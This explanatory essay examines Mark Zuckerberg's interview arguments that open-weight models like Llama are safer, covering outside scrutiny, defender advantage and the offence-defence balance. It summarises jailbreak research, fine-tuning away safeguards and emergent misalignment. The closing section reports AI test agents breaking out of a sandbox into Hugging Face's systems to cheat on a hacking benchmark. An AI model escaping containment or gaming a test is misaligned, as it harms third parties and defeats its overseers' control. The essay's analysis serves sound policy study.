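# Mark Zuckerberg's spoken arguments that open-weight AI is safer

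## Open weights, Llama and the record of Zuckerberg's interviews

In several long interviews about AI between 2023 and 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, argued that AI is safer when companies let anyone download their models, as Meta did with its Llama family. He gave four reasons. First, outsiders who can examine a model find its faults, which makes it more secure. Second, defenders with strong AI will outweigh bad actors who also have AI. Third, companies can't keep their models from Chinese spies by keeping them secret. Fourth, he considered it dangerous in itself for one institution to have far stronger AI than everyone else, which is usually called concentration of power.

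Zuckerberg made most of his spoken argument in three podcast interviews, one with Lex Fridman in June 2023 and two with Dwarkesh Patel, in April 2024 and April 2025. Both hosts regularly interview people who build AI, and they ask more technical questions than a television interviewer would.

### What a person gets with the weights

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights ("parameters" means much the same). Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and they store whatever the model has learned. The largest version of the first Llama had 65 billion of them.

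Finding the right weights is the expensive part. Siegler's *Riding Llamas and Wakeboards* quotes a Bloomberg report in which Zuckerberg put the computing cost of the Llama 3 models at "hundreds of millions of dollars". Anyone who has the finished weights avoids that cost but still needs code and suitable hardware to run them, and for the largest models the hardware is a real obstacle.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models to themselves (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Their customers send questions to the company's servers through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program use another). The company can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or change the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the developer publishes the training data. People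 who have the file can run the model unmonitored on their own machines, and they can alter it.

Altering an open-weight model mostly means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. A company might fine-tune a model to answer its customers in its own style. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers add many of them by fine-tuning, so a person with the weights can remove those the same way, and can leave off any filter that runs alongside the model. Another technique is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on much of the other's ability. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025 that distillation could keep 90 or 95% of a big model's intelligence in a model a tenth of the size. That was a rough spoken estimate, but it explains why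 he thought a model too large for most people to run was still worth giving away.

By June 2023, four months after the first Llama's release, hobbyists were running it on laptops, and volunteers had written llama.cpp, a leaner program for running it. Zuckerberg told Fridman that Meta's own copies needed far less computing power as a result.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. Meta can take the file off its site, but existing copies keep working, and if someone finds a dangerous fault, Meta can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. This permanence appeals to developers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg complained that API providers can "change the API on you overnight" and said people want a model "that no one is going to take away from them". Because mistakes are permanent too, much of the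 dispute over open weights concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Most of the rest concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology, once widely held, helps attackers or defenders more.

Zuckerberg usually calls this "open source", a phrase programmers have long used for software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. In the stricter sense, an open-source AI system needs an unrestricted licence and enough material for an outsider to study and rebuild it. Llama has neither, because its licence has limits and Meta does not publish the training data. A competent programmer can read source code and work out what it does, but can learn almost nothing directly from reading a list of 65 billion numbers. This difference matters when Zuckerberg reasons from the record of open-source software to AI, as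 he was already doing in 2023. He does know the objection about licensing, which he attributed in 2025 to "open-source purists".

### The Llama releases and their licence

- February 2023: Meta gives researchers the first Llama, under a licence that forbids commercial use. In early March somebody posts the weights publicly.
- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and now allows most companies to use it commercially.
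- 18 April 2024: Meta releases Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. By Zuckerberg's account the smaller one is nearly as capable as the largest Llama 2.
- 23 July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, including a model with 405 billion parameters that it presents as a match for the leading closed models.
- April 2025: Meta releases the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announces a much larger one, Behemoth, with more than two trillion parameters.

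Zuckerberg was relaxed about the leak of the first Llama. He told Fridman that Meta had shared the model with so many researchers that "it did leave the building", and added that no reputable company was putting it into commercial products. Once the weights are out, a licence probably does restrain firms that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does very little to stop anyone else.

Since Llama 2, the licence has required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before a version's release to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The purpose is commercial. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that Meta wanted a share of the revenue if a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon resold the model. A year later, Patel pointed out that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with almost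 no conditions, and that Meta also required products to carry the words "built with Llama". Zuckerberg did not think the terms were onerous, but he said Meta would have to reconsider if they started driving developers to other models.

Llama's terms cover safety in a separate document, the acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The policy ruled out military use for everyone until November 2024, when Meta offered Llama to the US military. Like the rest of the licence, the policy is a promise that users make, and nothing in the downloaded file enforces it.

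### The interviews

The record includes three more interviews besides the podcasts with Fridman and Patel. Two came out with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Rowan Cheung, who runs an AI newsletter, published written extracts from one as *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), and Bloomberg's Emily Chang released the other as a video and a podcast, *The AI Era of Mark Zuckerberg*. The third appeared in Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business.

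| Date | Interviewer | Occasion | Which of the four reasons appears | Form of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Fridman | No Llama launch; Meta was deciding how to release Llama 2 | Scrutiny; concentration of power | Machine transcript |
| April 2024 | Patel | Release of Llama 3 | Scrutiny; stronger defenders; concentration of power | Transcript edited by a person |
| July 2024 | Cheung | Release of Llama 3.1 | Concentration of power, mostly as a matter of who benefits | Quotations chosen by the publisher |
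| July 2024 | Chang | Release of Llama 3.1 | Scrutiny, in one remark | Anonymous transcript of the video |
| April 2025 | Patel | First Llama 4 models | None in its earlier form; he argues for an American standard | Transcript edited by a person |
| May 2025 | Stratechery | Recorded the day before LlamaCon, Meta's conference for developers | None; he argues from developers' control and cost | Lightly edited transcript |

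"American standard" in the fifth row is shorthand for the claim that the world will build on one family of open models, and that this family should come from the US.

The argument about Chinese spies is missing from the table. Zuckerberg made it in writing, in an open letter that Meta published alongside Llama 3.1, but it is much harder to find him saying it aloud. In April 2024 Patel listed several reasons for Meta to keep its options open, including that China might use an open model to catch up with American AI. Zuckerberg said "Yeah", and the conversation moved on to the metaverse. Three months later he told Chang that it was "really wrong" to want to "lock it all down" against China, but his reasons were economic and he did not mention theft. He said that the US does well out of open and decentralised innovation, and that it can realistically hope for a lead of six to eight months, not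 five or ten years. He is most likely to have made the spying argument aloud in Cheung's video, *Mark Zuckerberg on Llama 3.1, Open Source, AI Agents, Safety, and more* (2024), which has a chapter of a little over two minutes on "Open source and global competition", but the extracts that Cheung published contain nothing about China.

Those extracts also show how easily Zuckerberg's letter can be confused with his spoken remarks. In the commentary, Cheung quotes Zuckerberg as calling open-source AI "safer than the alternative of closed development" but doesn't say whether the phrase comes from the interview or the letter, which Cheung discusses on the same page. The quotation therefore can't serve as evidence of what Zuckerberg argued when someone was there to respond.

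### How far to trust the transcripts

Whisper, a speech-recognition program, produced the Fridman transcript, which contains errors. It misspells the host's name as "Friedman" and has "punched" where Zuckerberg evidently said that Meta had "punted" on a commercial licence for the first Llama. Readers also have to work out who is speaking. The meaning of a long answer is still clear, but a single surprising word might be a transcription error.

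Patel's texts are tidier than the speech they record. In a rougher transcript of the 2025 conversation, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, the first answer has many uses of "um" and "I mean", and Patel's published version drops nearly all of them. The content is the same, but the cleaner prose makes Zuckerberg sound more certain, so a reader who wants to judge how sure he sounded on some point should go to the recording.

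The Chang interview needs the most care. Its fullest English text, Coconote's *Zuckaissance*, has no named transcriber, but parts of it match other sources. A long remark about companies overbuilding their data centres is almost word for word the quotation from Bloomberg's own article that Siegler reproduces. The China passage agrees closely with a news report in The Express Tribune, including the lead of six to eight months. The transcript is therefore a decent guide to the video, but the video runs for 24 minutes and the podcast version for 57, so Zuckerberg may have said more about safety than the transcript records.

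A much worse version, ChainCatcher's *Zuckerberg's In-Depth Interview* (2024), is an English rendering of a Chinese compilation whose editors say they reordered some questions and made additions and cuts. Zuckerberg calls public scrutiny of Meta "generally healthy" in Coconote's transcript, but in ChainCatcher's he approves of regulation as well. In ChainCatcher's headline, he calls the AI competition between the US and China completely wrong, though he had called only one way of conducting it wrong.

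The Zuckerberg Files, an archive at Marquette University that tries to collect everything Zuckerberg has said in public, is the best starting point for further research. It launched in 2013 and holds over 1,700 transcripts and more than 300 videos from 2004 to 2024. Michael Zimmer, a scholar of privacy and data ethics, curates it. The catalogue is open to all and is useful for establishing dates. For example, its record of the first Patel interview, *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3* (2024), dates the video to 18 April 2024, the day Llama 3 came out. The full texts are password-protected, and researchers have to apply for access. The curators give no warranties about the contents, and the archive does not cover the 2025 interviews.

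The table doesn't include all of Zuckerberg's interviews. In September 2024 he spoke for an hour and a half before an audience of 6,000 in San Francisco, in *The Mark Zuckerberg Interview* (2024). He also spoke to Alex Heath of The Verge at a Meta conference that autumn, and appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025.

### What an interview is good for

Unlike a letter, an interview lets the other person object and puts Zuckerberg's answer on the record. In April 2024, Patel pointed out that if Meta's protection against misuse was fine-tuning, anyone with the weights could fine-tune it away. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, and agreed that it was an issue. He then turned to a different argument for open weights, the danger of one institution having much stronger AI than everyone else.

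But these interviews were rarely neutral occasions. Patel opened the same conversation by asking about the releases due out with the episode, and mentioned material that Meta had shared beforehand. Stratechery's interviewer had a briefing on the LlamaCon announcements. The practice continued after Llama, and Nolan describes Zuckerberg's interviews around Meta's model launch of August 2026 as part of a "coordinated media blitz". An executive with a product coming out has a strong incentive to present a business decision as a public good. The interviews can show which reasons Zuckerberg was willing to defend and when he stopped giving them, but not whether he would have released the models without the safety reasons.

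The Fridman conversation differs somewhat from the other interviews because Meta was not launching a Llama model that day, and Zuckerberg said he had no news to announce. He was also more openly undecided in it than in the others. He was confident that releasing the models of 2023 did more good than harm, and he thought there was a good argument that this would stay true as AI approached superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. But he told Fridman that he "certainly [had] not decided" on that yet.

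## The argument that public scrutiny makes models safer

Zuckerberg took this argument from ordinary software. In June 2023 he told Fridman that open-source software tends to be more secure "because you have more people looking at it openly" and finding holes in it. He contrasted it with software that companies develop "in a silo" and protect through obscurity, counting on attackers not to know how it works. He then applied the point to AI, saying that "for the scale of what we're seeing now" openness made models more likely to be well aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers and users intend.

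Zuckerberg returned to the argument near the end of the conversation, when Fridman asked whether building superintelligence might corrupt him. He said that once the code is public, "anyone can see the vulnerabilities", people experiment with it in many ways, and the systems "just get hardened". He thought this view of open source was widely accepted.

Zuckerberg was partly speaking from experience. Meta had published its server designs through the Open Compute Project, expecting that wider use would make them more efficient and save Meta money, and he told Fridman that this had worked. But that example, like llama.cpp, shows a gain in efficiency rather than security. He also said that Meta keeps the core code of WhatsApp and Instagram closed because it is too specific to be useful to many other people. If publishing code reliably made it safer, apps with billions of users would be obvious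 candidates, so security can't have been the deciding factor there.

In April 2024 Zuckerberg gave Patel a version of this argument that was more about the world's software than about the model. He said that someone who went back a year or two in time, knowing the security holes found since, could break into almost any system, and that a very intelligent AI might be able to do much the same. His remedy was open source, because improvements would then spread beyond one company's products to banks, hospitals and governments. He argued that software becomes more secure when "more people can bang on it", and that "the world can get upgraded together pretty quickly".

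Zuckerberg's argument mixes two separate claims. The first is that a model gets safer if outsiders find its faults, which is the argument from scrutiny. He also claims that if everyone has good AI, people can use it to repair the software of banks and hospitals, but this is an argument about stronger defenders.

Zuckerberg did not spell out the steps that lead from more people looking to a safer model. The argument needs at least these:

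1. Outsiders can find the model's faults.
2. They report the faults instead of keeping or exploiting them.
3. Somebody can repair the faults.
4. The repairs reach every copy in use.

For the argument to hold, open release also has to do better on these points than a closed company does with its own testers and customer complaints. Otherwise the benefit comes from having many users, and publishing the weights adds nothing.

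### Is a closed model "security through obscurity"?

"Security through obscurity" has a bad name because a system that relies on keeping its design secret is no longer safe once someone works out the design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and security engineers still treat this as a basic rule.

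A closed AI company hides how its model works, but it also controls access to the model, so it can filter requests and close accounts. Those controls work to some degree even against an attacker who understands the model well. In this respect, private weights are closer to Kerckhoffs's key, which is meant to be secret, than to a secret design.

Obscurity also seems to protect closed models a little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on which more than 100 experts advised, that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Such weaknesses are harder to find by running the closed models alone. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that the weaknesses exist either way, and that a company is better off knowing about them.

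### Heartbleed, a flaw in ordinary software

OpenSSL is a free library of code that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a mistake in a minor feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states how long it is, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private encryption key.

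The mistake was in public code for two years before anyone reported it. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it while auditing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently while working on a tool that tests software from the outside. On 7 April 2014, OpenSSL's developers published a fix of a few lines that compare the stated length with the real one and discard the message if they don't match. Anyone who could read the programming language C could confirm that the fix worked.

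Most of this fits Zuckerberg's argument well. Outsiders found and reported the fault, and the repair was small and public. The two years it took to find the fault are less encouraging. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time, and far more people depended on the code than ever looked at it. The repair also did not reach every copy. In January 2017 Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still counted nearly 200,000 vulnerable services.

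### Finding and reporting a model's faults

Researchers have to study Llama by running it and measuring what happens, because nobody can audit its weights the way Mehta audited OpenSSL. With a closed model they mostly see the output text, but with the weights they can also record the model's internal states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), calculate the exact probability it gives to any piece of text, and alter the model to see what changes. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), this is enough for many questions in interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, but not for all of them. Closed models allow only limited and noisy evaluation from their text, and when they do report probabilities, it is unclear how those are calculated.

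One study of Llama shows the difference. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of particular books a model had memorised. They cut each book into overlapping passages, gave the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 probabilities, so to have an even chance of reproducing the passage, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had at least an even chance of reproducing passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For the largest version of the first Llama, the figure was 4.4%.

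An outsider with only a chat window could have got Llama 3.1 to recite some Harry Potter, but could hardly have measured how likely it was to recite a given passage. If the chance is one in 10,000, a tester needs tens of thousands of attempts to estimate it by sampling, and then has to do the same for the next passage. With the weights, the tester can calculate the chance in a single run. Reciting Harry Potter is a legal problem rather than a threat to life, but the method would work just as well on dangerous text.

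Outside researchers found one of the more surprising alignment faults of recent years without having the model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set, and some of these answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

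Outside researchers needed a model's weights to explain emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on bad medical advice, using only nine very small added components, and recorded its internal states as it answered questions. The average state during harmful answers differed from the average during normal ones in a particular direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the calculations of other fine-tuned versions, including some trained on different data, most of the harmful behaviour went away. OpenAI staff reported a comparable pattern inside GPT-4o the same month, but nobody outside the company could have looked for it there because the model's weights were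 not public.

Independent safety research is more useful when the open model is close to the best available. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite the release of DeepSeek R1, which let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Bengio and colleagues agree that open release lets more people test a model and makes it more likely that someone will identify harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed". The Heartbleed bug, for example, went undetected in OpenSSL's public code for about two years.

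Whether people report what they find depends on who they are. Academics publish, and some warn the companies first. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama, to compute strings of odd-looking text that made it comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models, succeeding on about two-thirds of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the closed models' developers before publishing. A criminal with the same files and skills could have run the same calculation and told nobody. Public source code carries the same risk, which software developers have long accepted, largely because a defender who learns of a hole can close it.

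### Repairing a model that people have already downloaded

The repair for Heartbleed changed only a few lines of OpenSSL. Llama 3.1 has no equivalent lines that Meta could change to remove the memorised text of Harry Potter. As far as anyone knows, that text is spread across weights that the model also uses for other things. Meta could fine-tune the model to decline to recite the text, but the model would still contain it, and Casper and colleagues say that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. Fine-tuning can also cause unintended changes in behaviour, which were dramatic in the GPT-4o experiment. Model developers can often make a fault rarer, but unlike OpenSSL's developers, they usually can't show that it is gone.

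The more promising safeguards are applied before a model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering had little effect when applied to gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

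The researchers could not have run this experiment with Llama's weights alone, because they had to control the training data. The experiment also gives Meta nothing to send to people who already have a Llama model, because developers can use the result only by training a new model.

Even a good fix has to reach the people using the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI cases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues also treat release as irreversible, though they note that hosting sites can deter casual misusers by taking a model down. Companies that build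 on a model inherit its flaws.

The GPT-4o case is awkward for Zuckerberg, because the public found the fault in a closed model and the repair reached everybody at once. It is also a little awkward for his opponents, because OpenAI's central control had delivered the bad update to everybody, while a person running downloaded weights would have kept the older version.

Some software users also fail to upgrade, as the 200,000 unrepaired services show. The more important difference between software and models is who the fault harms. A website that ran the flawed OpenSSL put itself and its own customers at risk, so its owner had every reason to upgrade. The software analogy works quite well for model faults that also hurt the user. If Llama writes insecure code, or a malicious web page can trick it into leaking a company's files, the company will want the better version, even though it may have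 to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing on the new weights. The analogy works very badly for faults that help the user hurt someone else. If a model will help with something dangerous, the person most interested in that fault wants to keep it. That person will not upgrade, and can remove the safeguards from a newer model anyway.

Safety lessons from open models spread more easily than fixes to them. Zuckerberg told Fridman that much of the useful feedback on the first Llama concerned ways to fine-tune models to be safer and more aligned, and that Meta was learning from the best of these as it worked on the next version. He also liked an idea from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a broad community might fine-tune a model together, as volunteers write Wikipedia. That would be much closer to real open-source development, where outsiders write fixes as well as report faults,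 but he said he had not worked out how to do it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an interim update to the survey by Bengio and colleagues, notes that companies with closed models frequently adopt safety practices first developed on open-weight models, but describes the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models themselves as still immature.

So scrutiny of one model makes later models safer, including other companies' models. This benefit is probably the strongest point in the argument's favor, but it does not mean that the released model is safer than it would have been behind an API.

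A developer can also get some of the scrutiny without publishing the weights to everyone. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways to do this, giving auditors full access before release and releasing the model in stages to progressively larger groups. Either can reveal a serious fault while the developer can still hold the model back. But the developer chooses who gets access and may never grant it to an academic it regards as a nuisance, whereas people could test OpenSSL and Llama without being on good terms with the developer. Staged release also depends on the early groups keeping the files to themselves. The first Llama was in effect released this way, and it leaked within weeks.

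### How far Zuckerberg took the argument

Outsiders can find faults in models, and open weights let them find and explain some they otherwise could not. Researchers mostly report what they find. But the argument fails on repairing faults and distributing the fixes, because repairs often have to wait for the next model and nobody will update the copies most likely to cause harm.

How much this matters depends on what the faulty model can do. If an old Llama can do nothing worse than reproduce a novel or give bad advice, the old copies are tolerable while researchers learn from them. Zuckerberg's 2023 argument was limited to models like these. He described the models of the time as "still very basic tools" and said that Llama was roughly a tenth of the size of the largest models from OpenAI and Google. He told Fridman that for something closer to superintelligence, "you'd have to discuss that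 more".

Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that Meta would look at what outsiders and its own staff observed in its models, see what it could mitigate, and then decide whether to release the next one. If a model's abilities changed qualitatively in a way that made release irresponsible, Meta would not release it. This is a sensible way to learn from survivable mistakes, but it offers little protection against a model whose first serious fault is catastrophic, because outsiders would find that fault only after they had the weights.

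By July 2025 Zuckerberg was stressing the limits of open-sourcing more than the scrutiny argument. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He returned to the scrutiny argument in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, his Meta essay about superintelligence, writing that widely deployed open-source systems "have proven more secure" because more people can find weaknesses, harden the systems and upgrade. That passage is about ordinary software, which people can patch. He bases his case for spreading powerful AI on what defenders would do with it.

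## The argument that stronger defensive AI will outweigh bad actors

In April 2024 Patel spent about ten minutes asking Zuckerberg what bad actors might do with an open model. Zuckerberg's answers are his fullest spoken argument that defenders with strong AI will keep bad actors in check.

Patel first objected that anyone with the weights could fine-tune away Llama's safeguards. He imagined a future model that advised someone growing smallpox as an expert colleague would, though he thought models at the time were very far from this. Zuckerberg replied, "That's true." He expected most people to use Llama unmodified and some people acting in bad faith to try to remove its protections.

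Zuckerberg then made a comparison with a hacker who travels back in time a year or two. The hacker can break into almost anything only because nobody else has found the security holes yet. If banks and hospitals have an AI as good as the attacker's, they can find and close the holes themselves.

Patel found this plausible but asked how, mechanically, other people's open models would stop somebody from causing mayhem with theirs. He asked whether, if the threat was a bioweapon, the rest of the world would just have to develop vaccines very fast. Zuckerberg returned to computer security, saying that someone with a weaker AI who attacks a system that a stronger AI protects "will succeed less". Patel asked how he knew that everything in the world was like that, and what would happen if bioweapons weren't.

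Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure this argument applied to everything. He thought it made sense to worry about bioweapons, and suggested that developers could try not to train certain knowledge into a model. He also accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI that could understand the threat and counter it. By this point he had granted that safeguards won't stop a determined person and that strong defensive AI may not be enough in every field.

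Zuckerberg's practical model was Facebook, where he told Patel that Meta fights misinformation by building AI systems smarter than its adversaries'. He said some abuse hardly adapts because "people aren't getting better at being racist", but governments that interfere in elections try new techniques when Meta blocks old ones, and their advanced technology improves every year. He called this an arms race and thought Meta was winning it.

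Facebook is unusually easy to defend because Meta can inspect public posts, delete them, even if it missed them at first, close accounts and change its filters for the whole network at once. A hospital has no such control over its attackers. Zuckerberg also said Meta was winning because its AI was better than the attackers'. When a company releases a model's weights, attackers and defenders get the same model, so the defenders' advantage has to come from something other than a better model.

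### Why Zuckerberg expects defenders to be stronger

In his open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg wrote that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. A defender with more computing power can run more copies of the same model, for longer, on the same problem. Zuckerberg treated hostile governments separately because they also have plenty of computing power.

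He made the argument again in his Meta essay of August 2026, adding that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models as well. He compared defenders to the police and the army, who have more weapons than criminals, and wrote that society has to make sure this advantage lasts.

Zuckerberg is surely right that defenders have more compute in total, but his argument also requires them to use it on the systems attackers target, before the attackers reach them. Defence also has to gain at least as much from extra AI as attack does, because otherwise a small group could do great damage with a fraction of the defenders' resources.

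A total is also a poor measure of how well any particular victim is defended. A regional hospital may have two people looking after its computers, while the gang attacking it rents as many servers as it can pay for. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to update their defences, states that an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. Large companies can do part of the hospital's work. If Microsoft uses its own AI to find a security flaw in Windows, it can send every customer the fix, and the hospital only has to install it. That helps with software that a large company still maintains, but much less with old medical equipment or a program that a contractor wrote ten years ago.

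### Whether defence keeps up as both sides get better AI

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) define the offence-defence balance as the relative ease of attacking and defending. They write the attacker's expected success as a function of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's, D. They can then measure the balance by dividing D by the smallest A that gets the attacker a chosen level of success. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would need $3 million to get in, the result is one third, and a higher number would mean an easier attack.

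This number can change as both sides invest more, even if they always invest equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe show how with a simple model of software flaws. A system has N flaws that nobody has found. Each side searches at random and finds one flaw per unit of effort until none are left. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and the expected number of those is:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

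Suppose there are 10 flaws and both sides make the same effort. The attacker ends up with this many usable flaws on average:

| Effort by each side | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because two people searching a large system rarely find the same flaws. Later the defender has found most of them, leaving little to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a line of troops has gaps until it is dense enough, but they think missile defence probably doesn't follow it.

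Zuckerberg's assumption that defenders have more compute makes a large difference in this model. If the defender always puts in three times as much effort as the attacker, the attacker's best result falls from 2.5 usable flaws to about 0.8, and the attacker runs out of flaws much sooner. There is still a stretch in which better tools for everyone lead to more successful attacks.

The model leaves out some difficulties for the defender. In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice the defender still has to write a fix and get people to install it. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, even though programmers write new code every day.

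Zuckerberg omits a point that would support his argument. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised search tools might overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, and that this would help the defender. Open weights could strengthen the effect, since an attacker and a defender who run the same model will tend to find the same flaws. This is probably the best technical reason to think that open release helps defenders. They wouldn't need better AI than attackers, but they would need to run the model first, or at least repair the flaws they find before someone else uses them.

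Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that automated flaw-finding would have an ambiguous effect in the short run, but that it would decisively favour defence in the long run if the tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Zuckerberg made a similar long-run prediction in his 2026 essay. He wrote that strong, widely deployed AI will "definitively" make systems more secure once superintelligence can make most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning that people can prove it lacks certain kinds of flaw.

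For the years before this happens, Zuckerberg proposed in the Meta essay that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, and engineers to help it find and repair holes in critical systems. This is a sensible proposal, but it would give selected defenders a head start, which publishing a model's weights does not do, because everyone can download them on the same day. A company could do both by releasing the weights later, but then the defenders' safety would depend partly on a period in which the model is not open.

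### Fewer successful attacks on each system can still mean a breach somewhere

Zuckerberg's claim that a weaker attacker "will succeed less" is about the chance of breaking into a system with a strong defender. The total harm also depends on how many systems people attack, how often, and how much damage each success does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the offence-defence balance, including the difficulty of an attack and the extent of the damage. People can easily mistake evidence about the difficulty of attacks for evidence about the damage they do.

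In an invented example, attackers try once to break into each of 10,000 systems, and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of breaches is 10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. If better defensive AI cuts the chance per system a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the expected number falls to 0.1, but the chance of at least one breach is still about 10%.

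If the attackers try every system again each month, the chance of at least one breach within a year is about 70%, even with the better defence. AI also makes attempts take less effort, so attackers will probably make more of them. If AI halves the success rate of each attempt but makes attackers try ten times as often, five times as many attacks succeed.

For ordinary crime, people should care most about the expected number of breaches. Going from 10 hospitals locked out of their records to a one-in-ten chance of a single case would be a great improvement, and a defender could reasonably accept the remaining risk. The chance of at least one successful attack matters much more if a single attack could kill a very large number of people. Defensive AI that is good enough for computer security can therefore still leave an unacceptable risk in biology.

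The figures assume that each system succeeds or fails independently. Systems often run the same software, so one flaw can expose many of them at once, and one repair can protect them all. The chance of at least one breach might then be lower than the example suggests, but a breach could be much larger.

### The Hugging Face break-in

By 2026, AI systems could do a good deal of hacking without human help. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) quotes results from ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a real, known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and each of the other combinations of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. So at the time of the test, a small difference in model generation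 made a large difference in hacking ability.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran this test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. To measure their full ability, it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters it uses for customers. The agents broke out of OpenAI's isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems to try to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the unreleased model was mainly responsible for the break-in.

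Hugging Face did not know any of this when it published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure describes an intruder that took credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets, but staff found no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. Hugging Face's own AI sorted through security alerts and helped to flag the break-in.

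The staff then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent parts of it to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours, which would normally have taken days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company's systems.

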